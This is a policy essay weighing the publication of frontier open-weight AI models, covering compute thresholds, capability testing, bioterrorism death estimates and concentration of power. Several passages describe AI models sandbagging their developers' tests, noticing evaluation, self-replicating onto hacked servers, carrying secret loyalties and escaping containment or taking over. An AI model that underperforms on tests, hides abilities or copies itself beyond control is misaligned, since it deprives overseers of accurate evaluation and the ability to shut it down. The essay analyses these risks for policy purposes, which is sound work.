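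These are strong reasons to use compute in a rule about training, but weaker reasons to use it in a rule about publishing weights. By the time a developer decides whether to publish, people can test the model itself, so knowing its compute in advance matters much less.

For a model like K3, capability is easier to verify than training compute, which reverses compute's usual advantage. Anyone with enough hardware can download K3 and measure what it does, while nobody outside Moonshot can work out its training compute. Before the weights came out, a commenter on Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* put its active parameters at perhaps 65 billion, but the true figure was 60% higher. Compute is easy to verify only if developers have to disclose it or let inspectors in.

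### Why a fixed compute line stops working

The most familiar objection to defining frontier models by training compute is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest. Moonshot reports that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, which came out a year earlier.

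Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments can respond by lowering the compute threshold, and in an emergency the treaty would let an official lower it immediately for thirty days. But *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

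This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. A compute limit might by itself restrict some research, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But the limit would have to cover experiments as well as finished models.

Distillation is also a problem for compute thresholds, because a developer that distils a stronger model gets some of the benefit of that model's training without having to count the FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could stay under a threshold by distilling and reusing existing models. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by also counting the original model's compute when someone distils it into a smaller one. This rule is easy to apply when a company distils its own model, but much harder when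 the original belongs to a rival that keeps its training compute secret. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled K3 in part from Anthropic's Claude, although he says this is far from the whole explanation for K3's quality.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. R1's strength came partly from this kind of reasoning. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attaches any obligation to computation done during use.

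*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. For a closed model, a regulator could ask the provider how much inference compute it allows customers. For an open-weight model, each downloader decides how much to use, and someone planning an attack may use far more than the developer did in testing. The formula therefore has no single value for inference compute on the day of release.

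Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The Commission concedes part of this, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but considers it the most appropriate measure for now. The comparison of Llama and R1 supports Hooker's criticism where a single threshold decides which models can be released. It is weaker evidence against MIRI's approach, which sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin for error and tries to stop the algorithms from improving.

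### The reliability of capability tests

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems. It might, for example, prohibit publishing any model that meaningfully helps a novice make a biological weapon. Testers would measure that ability directly, whether it came from enormous training runs, clever algorithms or distillation, and they could let the model reason for as long as an attacker would. Such tests would have ranked R1 above Llama.

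Capability tests are better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. A model coaching a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure is good evidence against publishing it, but if it fails to, the testers may not have found the right way to ask. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) says developers should have to answer three questions rigorously: whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, whether the test tasks, which are usually harmless stand-ins, really measure the dangerous ability, and whether the list of dangers covers all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. MIRI thought existing tests covered only an extremely small fraction of what models might be able to do.

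K3 shows how hard the first question can be. Soon after its launch, one tester reported that it was excellent at programming but strangely weak at hacking, which uses largely the same skills. Another placed it about level with GPT-5.5 on a private cybersecurity benchmark. One possible explanation for the weakness, which Mowshowitz discusses, is that Moonshot trained K3 largely on the outputs of Claude Fable and that Fable refuses hacking requests, so K3 saw few examples of hacking. In that case, K3 did poorly more because it lacked examples than because it lacked ability. Someone who downloaded it could supply the examples by fine-tuning, so a developer that tested K3 without fine-tuning it would underestimate how well it could hack.

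Developers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks themselves before deciding whether to publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This brings the test much closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it still covers only the methods known at the time, and attackers can use better ones developed later.

The problem MIRI raised about Claude 3 Opus, that a model may notice it is being tested, matters most in tests for loss of control, where evaluators want to learn what a model would do if left alone. In a misuse test, evaluators can train the model on the task and see how well it does, which makes it harder, though perhaps not impossible, for the model to hide an ability.

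Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Moonshot ran K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, and Mowshowitz expected it to do worse in practice. Sometimes the relevant tests are missing. He complained that nobody seemed to be running standard biological risk tests on open models, even though K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus and GPT-5.5 on a computational biology benchmark.

Tests are probably most trustworthy for models far below the danger level. If a model still cannot manage most of the steps in an attack after an evaluator has fine-tuned it, a new prompting trick probably won't enable it to complete the attack. This is the best argument for conditional acceptance, but it gets weaker as models approach the danger level.

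### Distance behind the best closed model

A third way to define a frontier model is by comparison with the strongest models of the day. The AI Act also contains this definition. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This fixed threshold will diverge from the relative definition over time, because a model above the threshold stays there long after better models have overtaken it.

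A relative rule for weights might let developers publish any model at least six months behind the best closed one. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind at its launch, with six as his median guess, so people who agreed on the rule could still disagree about K3. But if "frontier" means the single best model in the world, someone who opposes only frontier releases would have had almost no open-weight releases to oppose. The readers who told Elmore in 2023 that Meta trailed the leaders were using this definition, while Elmore was thinking about the models Meta would eventually release under its policy.

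Whether a model's distance from the leading models is a sensible measure depends on which risk one is worried about. Suppose an open model is a year behind the leaders but can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Someone worried about misuse should oppose publishing it, because the existence of a better model doesn't make the pathogen less deadly. Someone worried mainly that releases speed up the leading companies has much less reason to care. If instead the best model in the world is open but can't yet do anything very dangerous, the first person could accept the release, while the second would have good reason to object. Two people who both say they oppose open frontier weights could therefore disagree about both models.

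The lag between closed and open models matters to misuse in one respect, since it gives defenders time. If a closed model can find software flaws months before an open one can, companies may be able to fix some of them first. Mowshowitz relies partly on this when he says that experience with the strongest closed models will hopefully help people prepare for open ones. But he judges K3 mainly by its abilities. He estimated a 10% chance that people would regret allowing its release and about a 2% chance that allowing it was a rather serious mistake. He thought releasing something as capable as Mythos would be far worse.

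A six-month rule, like one based on marginal risk, has the weakness that the permitted level of danger keeps rising. It would work especially badly alongside the pause that PauseAI and MIRI want. If closed development stopped, the strongest models would stop improving, and after six months the rule would let anyone publish a model just as strong.

The US government briefly adopted a relative test for closed weights. An export rule published in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, except those weaker than the best open model, on the reasoning that nobody would have much reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The rule exempted all published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

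### From distrust of tests to compute limits and blanket opposition

Which rule someone favours depends largely on how much they trust tests. Amodei thinks testing can show whether a particular open model is too risky, so mandatory testing makes sense to him. But if tests often miss dangerous abilities, some dangerous models would pass, and nobody could withdraw them once their weights were released.

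The chance of at least one error grows as more developers test their models. Suppose a good set of tests misses a dangerous ability one time in twenty. If ten dangerous models go through the tests, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets approved is about 40%. With open weights, one mistake is enough to make the ability available to everyone.

People who find this unacceptable can look for a rule that doesn't depend on testing each model, such as a low compute limit or blanket opposition to releases. A compute limit also applies before the dangerous model exists. Blanket opposition doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do after fine-tuning, and it leaves no threshold for companies to argue about, though people would still have to agree on which models count as frontier. Both rules hold back harmless models that researchers could have used, and Llama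 3.1 405B may well have been one.

Compute limits also depend on tests. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with less than that, using current algorithms, not to be dangerous, an expectation based only on observing what such models can do. Their treaty would have officials keep testing new models to adjust the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause, because of unknown risks, but proposes using them to set the compute threshold. The tests can be less accurate for this purpose, since an error about one model matters less when there is a wide margin and evidence from many others. But someone who thought tests revealed almost nothing would have no good reason to choose 10²⁴ over 10²³, and might sensibly oppose every release.

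## Irreversible release and the estimate of lives lost and saved

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Economists say that waiting has "option value" in situations like this, because whoever waits can use information that arrives in the meantime. If someone discovers a dangerous use for the model six months from now, a developer that waited can keep the weights private permanently.

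### When irreversibility is a reason to wait

Waiting prevents harm only if several things are true at once. The model has to be dangerous, evidence of the danger has to turn up during the wait, and nobody else can have published an equivalent model by then. Call the probability of danger p, the chance that the evidence turns up q, and the chance that somebody else publishes anyway r. If L is the size of the harm and c is the cost of the delay, and the probabilities are independent, waiting is worthwhile when:

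p × q × (1 − r) × L > c

Suppose p is 5%, q is 50%, the harm would cost $100 billion and the delay costs $1 billion. With no rival, waiting saves $2.5 billion on average, which is more than the delay costs, so the developer should wait. If there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model, the saving falls to $0.5 billion, which is less than the delay costs, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

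So irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to release the weights. If no new information is coming, q is zero, and the developer should compare the expected harm with the expected benefit. The argument about rivals is also easy to abuse, because five companies that would all prefer to wait might each publish on the grounds that the other four will. A law or treaty binding all five would lower r for each, which is one reason to prefer an international rule to voluntary restraint.

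The argument also favours delay over a permanent ban, because the option to release later is worth nothing if it will never be used. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a 2023 post, proposes a rule for delaying release, modelled on how cryptographers disclose security flaws. After Google's researchers broke SHA-1, a widely used scheme, they gave people 90 days to stop using it before releasing the full details. Under the proposed rule, an AI developer would work out what harm its model could enable, tell the people affected, and publish once society had defences in place, however long that took.

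The post's writer endorsed this plan only about halfway, mostly because of doubts that evaluators could foresee every harm. They might have no better tools than the public, and users would far outnumber them. A model could also be harmless on release and become dangerous a few months later when combined with a stronger closed model. One reader objected that nobody could rule out such an open-ended list of harms, so the plan would amount to a ban.

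How long a delay must be to be useful depends on the danger. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worried that capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. A six-month delay might let software companies fix many of the worst flaws in their products, but it would do little to prepare defences against an engineered virus.

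Waiting also has downsides. For people whose main fear is AI takeover, the largest may be lost research time. If superhuman AI is only a few years away, safety research that starts three years late could be useless. Greenblatt's 2025 essay is the most explicit attempt to weigh this lost time against the deaths a release might cause.

### From a small chance of a pandemic to 100,000 deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects, with a lot of uncertainty, that publishing these models' weights would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year than keeping the models closed with good safeguards.

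Most of those estimated deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thinks open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

These figures don't quite fit together. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total. Reaching 100,000 would take either an extra chance of about 0.33% or pandemics that kill 100 million people on average. Greenblatt's wording allows for both a higher chance and a higher average death toll. "Somewhat more" could mean 0.2% or so, and he notes that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the average. He also worries that one famous attack could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. But he doesn't show how he reaches 100,000,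 so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of three even if its assumptions are accepted.

One reader compared Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths with the toll of past epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that.

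Greenblatt also values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model through an API, and he doubts that it would. He would consider these releases harmful on balance if they had no effect on larger risks.

### Other forecasts of the same danger

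The best check on Greenblatt's number is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. Righetti modelled only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He assumed that AI would let an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack.

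In Righetti's model, the number of people able to engineer such a virus without being stopped rises from about 89,000 to nearly a million, though hardly any of them would want to. His figures imply roughly one release of an engineered virus every 20 years, compared with one every 130 years without the AI. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, the figure could reach 50,000.

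Righetti therefore thinks an epidemic is more likely than Greenblatt does, but expects it to kill far fewer people, about 2.5 million instead of 30 million. The gap between their estimates of total deaths may also be smaller than it looks. Multiplying Righetti's 1.0% by 2.5 million gives 25,000 deaths, well above the 14,000 he reports, because 14,000 is the median of a simulation whose results range from 1,200 to 305,000. With such a long upper tail, the average would be higher than the median, and a comparison of costs and benefits should use the average.

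Two surveys put similar questions to panels of experts and of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The first was the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Parry, Williams and colleagues later ran the second in connection with a laboratory trial and reported it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

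| Forecast | What AI can do in the scenario | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Coach 10% more science graduates to make influenza and help plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% | Epidemic started by a lone attacker |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
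| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Raise novices' success in the laboratory from 5% to 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |

All of these increases are larger than Greenblatt's 0.1%, but the events are mostly milder than COVID-19. An extra 1.2% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 1,200 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of one that kills 30 million means 360,000. Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths is well inside that range, so the surveys are consistent with it but can't confirm it.

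The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders. Publishing the weights would rule out the first measure, but screening would still work against someone using a downloaded model. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

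### Whether models have reached the level Greenblatt describes

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths depends on models actually helping amateurs. He suspected that some closed models of mid-2025 might already do so, because they beat expert virologists on the troubleshooting test. He gave OpenAI's o3 perhaps a 35% chance of exceeding the companies' own thresholds if someone drew out its full ability.

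The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied tested this more directly. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 AI models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

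The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a later study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study used computer tasks, where AI might help more than it does at a laboratory bench.

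Greenblatt became less definite. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, published in April 2026, he guessed that the best models without safeguards would seriously help would-be bioterrorists who were good at using them, but said that nobody knew how much. He doubted that the models then available to the public, with their safeguards, had more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism. Nobody had a good estimate of how many deaths from bioterrorism to expect without AI either, so it is hard to convert even a doubling of the risk into a number of lives.

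### How large a benefit would outweigh the deaths

Greenblatt thinks releases at this level probably do more good than harm because they might reduce the much greater danger he expects from later systems. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, through takeover and other causes. Open weights allow more outside research and raise public awareness, which might reduce this risk. Greater awareness might also make it harder for a small group to seize power using AI.

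He doesn't calculate how much they would have to reduce it, but we can work it out from his figures. If AI is expected to kill 20% of 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.6 billion deaths. If release leads to 100,000 deaths in a year, it would have to prevent about 1 in 16,000 of the 1.6 billion to save as many lives as it takes, which would lower the 20% to 19.9988%. Since nobody can withdraw the weights after a year, it makes more sense to count the deaths over a longer period. Over ten years, release would lead to a million deaths and would have to prevent about 1 in 1,600 of the 1.6 billion.

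The result depends considerably on the assumptions. The table below assumes ten years of release. Its lowest death rate is Righetti's central estimate of the increase due to AI, and its highest is near the top of his range.

| Deaths a year from release | Break-even if AI is expected to kill 20% of people | Break-even if AI is expected to kill 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
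| 100,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 55 |

Someone as pessimistic about takeover as Greenblatt needs only a tiny benefit to justify a release, while someone who expects governments and companies to handle the danger fairly well needs a much larger one. Greenblatt agrees that the more optimistic person probably shouldn't accept the deaths.

The small size of the required benefit doesn't show that release is justified, because nobody could measure a change of 1 in 1,600 in the risk of takeover, or even be sure of its direction. Open weights also help people outside the companies make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considers probably bad. If release raised the risk of takeover by 1 in 1,600 overall, it would cause twice as many deaths as the pandemics alone. Because so many more lives are at stake in a takeover than in the pandemics, the estimate depends almost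 entirely on whether open weights make takeover slightly less likely or slightly more likely. Greenblatt says he won't fully justify his view on that, because it depends on hard questions about the value of the extra research and awareness.

A single developer also has to consider what others will do. If a rival would publish an equally capable model six months later, one release causes only six months of additional deaths, about 50,000, and allows only six months of additional research. The rival's plans therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit of the release, so they don't justify a release that was harmful to begin with.

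The arithmetic leaves out the moral objection that the people who would die in a pandemic never agreed to the exchange, and that the benefit to everyone else is speculative. Greenblatt seems to take this objection seriously. He describes release as "a large tax in blood" and refuses to campaign for it. He thinks it would be an aggressive act for a company to publish such a model on its own authority, but he makes an exception for a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative citizens' assembly.

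He would also expect a company that publishes such a model to lobby for DNA screening and to filter virology out of the model's training data. He guesses that the filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third. If expected deaths fell to a third, the benefit needed to break even would also fall to a third.

### How much safety research uses large open models

One critic replied that Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and mostly worked with much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. A developer could publish small models and keep its largest one private. The small models would reach dangerous capabilities later than the largest one, and removing biology from their training data would cost the developer little, since customers who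 want the best performance choose the larger model anyway.

The answer was that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters, some of which were fairly close to the frontier, and would probably move to larger ones as the tools improved. The critic agreed that the benefits might grow. Both relied on impressions rather than a count of papers. A more recent example falls between their positions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, used open models with 27 billion to 122 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

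If most of the useful research can be done on mid-sized models, publishing the largest ones adds deaths without adding much benefit. This seems to be the most damaging reply to Greenblatt's argument, because it holds even if his fears about takeover are justified. The reply is weaker for research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as noticing that they are being tested.

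Greenblatt also concedes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers structured access to their models. Researchers want to fine-tune a model however they like, use a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. Companies could provide all three through structured access, but they may not do so, or may not give the same access to researchers who criticise them.

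Public awareness doesn't obviously require open weights either. Most people's first experience of modern AI was ChatGPT, which is closed. Open weights may help by letting outsiders demonstrate dangerous abilities that a company would rather not advertise, but a good access programme could allow that too.

### The level at which Greenblatt would change his mind

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance at higher levels of capability, and he names two in particular. The first is when models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. The second is when models are capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning they can copy themselves to new machines and keep themselves running without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing those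 would probably be bad too. He would also oppose a release that revealed important training methods unknown to other leading developers.

In April 2026 Greenblatt thought that AI was speeding up overall AI progress at the leading companies by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. The speedup in algorithms alone would have been somewhat larger, since they account for only part of that progress, but probably still below 1.5. If the best closed models pass 1.5, open models will reach it whenever they catch up.

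Replication is harder to judge. The open models in Palisade's tests broke into vulnerable servers, installed working copies of themselves and had those copies do the same. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Surviving for months on the open internet while people try to shut the copies down would be considerably harder than either.

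Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would probably stop publishing weights at this point even without a campaign. A critic objected that a model capable enough to be dangerous might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests. The developer would then publish it in good faith, and the model could spread beyond anyone's control. The critic considered this the main way that open releases could lead to extinction.

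Even a small probability of this matters in expected deaths, the measure Greenblatt uses. An additional 1-in-82,000 chance of human extinction adds as many expected deaths as a year of his bioweapon estimate. Nobody can test a model, open or closed, well enough to exclude a probability that low. Closed models can also escape, so the relevant question is how much risk publication adds. It might add very little for today's models and a great deal for one that its developer can barely control.

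### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similarly neutral position without estimating deaths. He argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once one has begun, citing the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He concludes that safety advocates should save their political effort for demanding early action against dangers where a reaction to the first small disaster would come too late.

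He thinks hacking is clearly not one of them, because if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits and panic will lead the government to ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Defenders with their own open models may also cope with the attacks, in which case the government will not have banned anything useful.

Bioterrorism worries Alexander more. But the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one. Many of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person, so an attacker can't easily kill large numbers with them. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. For example, an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would kill two, and he thinks that would be enough for a ban.

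Alexander's own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Righetti's figures make this look like a serious problem, because one release of an engineered virus every 20 years gives only about a 10% chance of a release in any two-year period. Cruder attacks, such as anthrax mailings, would presumably be more frequent, and Alexander also expects AI to increase the number of attempts. If neither produces a warning, he is relying on hacking to alarm governments enough that they restrict open weights before the biological danger arrives, but they might spend more on computer security instead.

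People also have to recognise a warning, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home may leave the police no sign that AI was involved. A ban would come after that model had spread, so it could only stop the publication of later ones. That would be enough if the first harmful models were only slightly dangerous, as Alexander expects, and if nobody had published a much worse one before the law took effect.

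Some people argue that open releases are useful because they produce warnings. They expect criminals to try the worst things they can think of with every new open model, so the public will learn what the model can do while the damage is still limited. A closed company's internal models may become far more dangerous before anyone outside knows. The argument is reasonable for misuse, but it depends on open models staying close enough to the frontier for the warning to arrive in time.

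Alexander doesn't apply his argument to AI takeover. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power would try to avoid alarming anyone until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster first. Even if there were one, preparing a defence could take years of research. He wants advocates to focus on this risk.

He does think that open weights add little to the danger of takeover. Nobody currently knows how to align AI, so there is no safe situation for open models to disrupt. If the closed companies learn to align their models, open models will be about six months behind, and the aligned AIs can use that time to warn people and prepare.

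He doesn't discuss an intermediate possibility. A company might have a model that it hasn't aligned but can still contain, by monitoring it, limiting what it can reach and switching it off when it misbehaves. Such a model could be reasonably safe as long as the company kept it on its own machines. Publishing the weights would release a misaligned model without that containment, and there would be no aligned AI six months ahead to deal with the consequences.

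## Wide access against concentrated power

A company that keeps a dangerous model on its own machines to contain it also controls who can use the model's abilities. Publishing the weights would spread those abilities to everyone with suitable hardware, including people who want to make weapons. Withholding the weights leaves the abilities with a few firms and the governments that have influence over those firms.

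*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes two camps. One fears what criminals and hostile states would do with powerful models. The other thinks the greatest danger is a few unelected people controlling a technology that everyone else depends on, and suspects that companies use safety as a reason to keep competitors out.

Many safety advocates fear both AI takeover and concentrated power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI takeover as the world's top problem and concentrated power among the most pressing. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 report on AI-assisted coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected" in *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the report. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also list police-state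 oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, but they think humanity could probably survive it. They expect a takeover to be permanent and plausibly to end in extinction. Someone who thinks an AI-backed dictatorship could also last forever has less reason to consider a takeover so much worse.

### How closed models could concentrate power

A business that builds on a closed model has to accept the supplier's prices and rules, and the supplier can withdraw access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open models could make poorer countries more dependent on infrastructure they don't control. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares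 the choice between open and closed models to one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", because users can only really own a model if its weights are open.

Dependence on suppliers is a real drawback, but people accept it in other industries. The danger is greater if a company has a much stronger model that outsiders know nothing about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and begins using it to gain power. Outsiders wouldn't know what the model could do, so they couldn't prepare. Someone who stole the model could attempt the same thing, so poor security at a closed company adds to the risk.

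AI could make it easier to seize a country, which has always taken the cooperation of many people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and may overthrow a government that badly mistreats the population they come from. Replacing them with AI systems would weaken both checks. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about large projects in general. The Manhattan Project's leaders needed the cooperation of the 130,000 people it employed at its peak, while someone with a large enough AI workforce would not need anyone's agreement.

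80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group might gain control of a country's military AI. Officials could have the systems trained to obey a particular leader instead of the law. A developer could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until the developer needs them. They could also pass that loyalty on to later systems they help build. A group with a large advantage in hacking could take over or disable others' systems.

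All of this is speculation about systems that don't exist yet. 80,000 Hours accepts that mature democracies almost never have coups and hopes that militaries will be cautious about autonomous weapons. Hadshar wrote its profile and co-wrote the coup report, so the two are not independent assessments. Both describe a plausible mechanism but give no way to estimate how likely it is.

It is also hard to tell a dangerous concentration of access from a responsible one. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public but gave selected partners early access to find and fix software flaws. *The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong post, calls this defensible but points out that Davidson's report warns about exclusive access and gives no clear way to distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know who chose the partners, what they could do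 with the model, and who checked.

### How far open weights would restore the balance

Open weights help most by reducing dependence on suppliers. Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, so most would have to rent the hardware. But they could choose between several hosts and switch if one raised its prices or refused their business. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists more competition, wider access in developing regions and a larger say in how AI is governed among the benefits. It adds that these benefits don't settle whether anyone should publish a particular frontier model.

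Open weights would help much less against a coup. A group's power depends on how many copies of a model it can run as well as on how good the model is. Even with published weights, a citizen who rents a server might run a few copies, while a company with its own data centres could run millions. The citizen's copies would also be worse, because companies keep their strongest models internal. A six-month lag might not matter much while progress is steady, but in the scenario that worries 80,000 Hours, AI has started to improve itself, and six months might be enough to build a lead that nobody can close.

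A simpler problem is that an executive planning to seize power would not publish the model they meant to use. Competitors would have to release models good enough to resist it, or a law would have to force everyone to publish.

One advantage of publishing weights is that outsiders could examine them for secret loyalties. But 80,000 Hours thinks even rigorous testing might miss such loyalties, and an army could use a different version from the published one.

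Asawa and Gonzalez argue that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but do not change who holds power. Open models as strong as the best closed ones might shift some power, but nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on them after release. They also doubt that private investors will fund enough of these stronger models, because the return is uncertain. Moonshot published K3 a month later, so some developers will evidently fund open models for now, but K3 was still months behind the best closed models.

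Open weights could make some coups easier. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that once open models have hacking abilities like those of Mythos, disrupting a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment will take fewer people. If so, a release would reduce the advantage of insiders at the leading companies but also give plotters elsewhere a new tool.

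Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about who gains. Suppose a group that is denied a model finds an equivalent some other way, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has nothing after t years is:

e^(−λt)

This is also the share of the model's usefulness that its release would add for that group at that date. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries such as intelligence agencies and 0.70 for ordinary defenders such as software maintainers. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year a release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Withholding the model would therefore leave the defenders further behind.

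Opportunistic criminals with no other way to get the model would gain nearly all of its capabilities from a release. Withholding the weights can widen the gap between the powerful and everyone else and still prevent more harm than it causes. Commey's model uses assumed rates, so it shows what someone would need to measure before claiming that openness helps the weak. In a different example, where defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, a release helps adversaries almost four times as much as it helps defenders.

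### Whether release would end in more surveillance

Mowshowitz turns the argument about freedom around. In TheZvi, he argues that publishing sufficiently advanced models leads to more state control than keeping them private would have done. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.
2. Once the models are capable enough, some people will use them to do enormous damage, or the models will do it themselves, and defences won't keep up.
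3. Governments will not put up with this. Dave Kasten, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees no world in which the US security establishment "lets all private individuals pose nation-state-level threats".
4. Governments can't recall the weights, so they will have to watch the people who might be running them.

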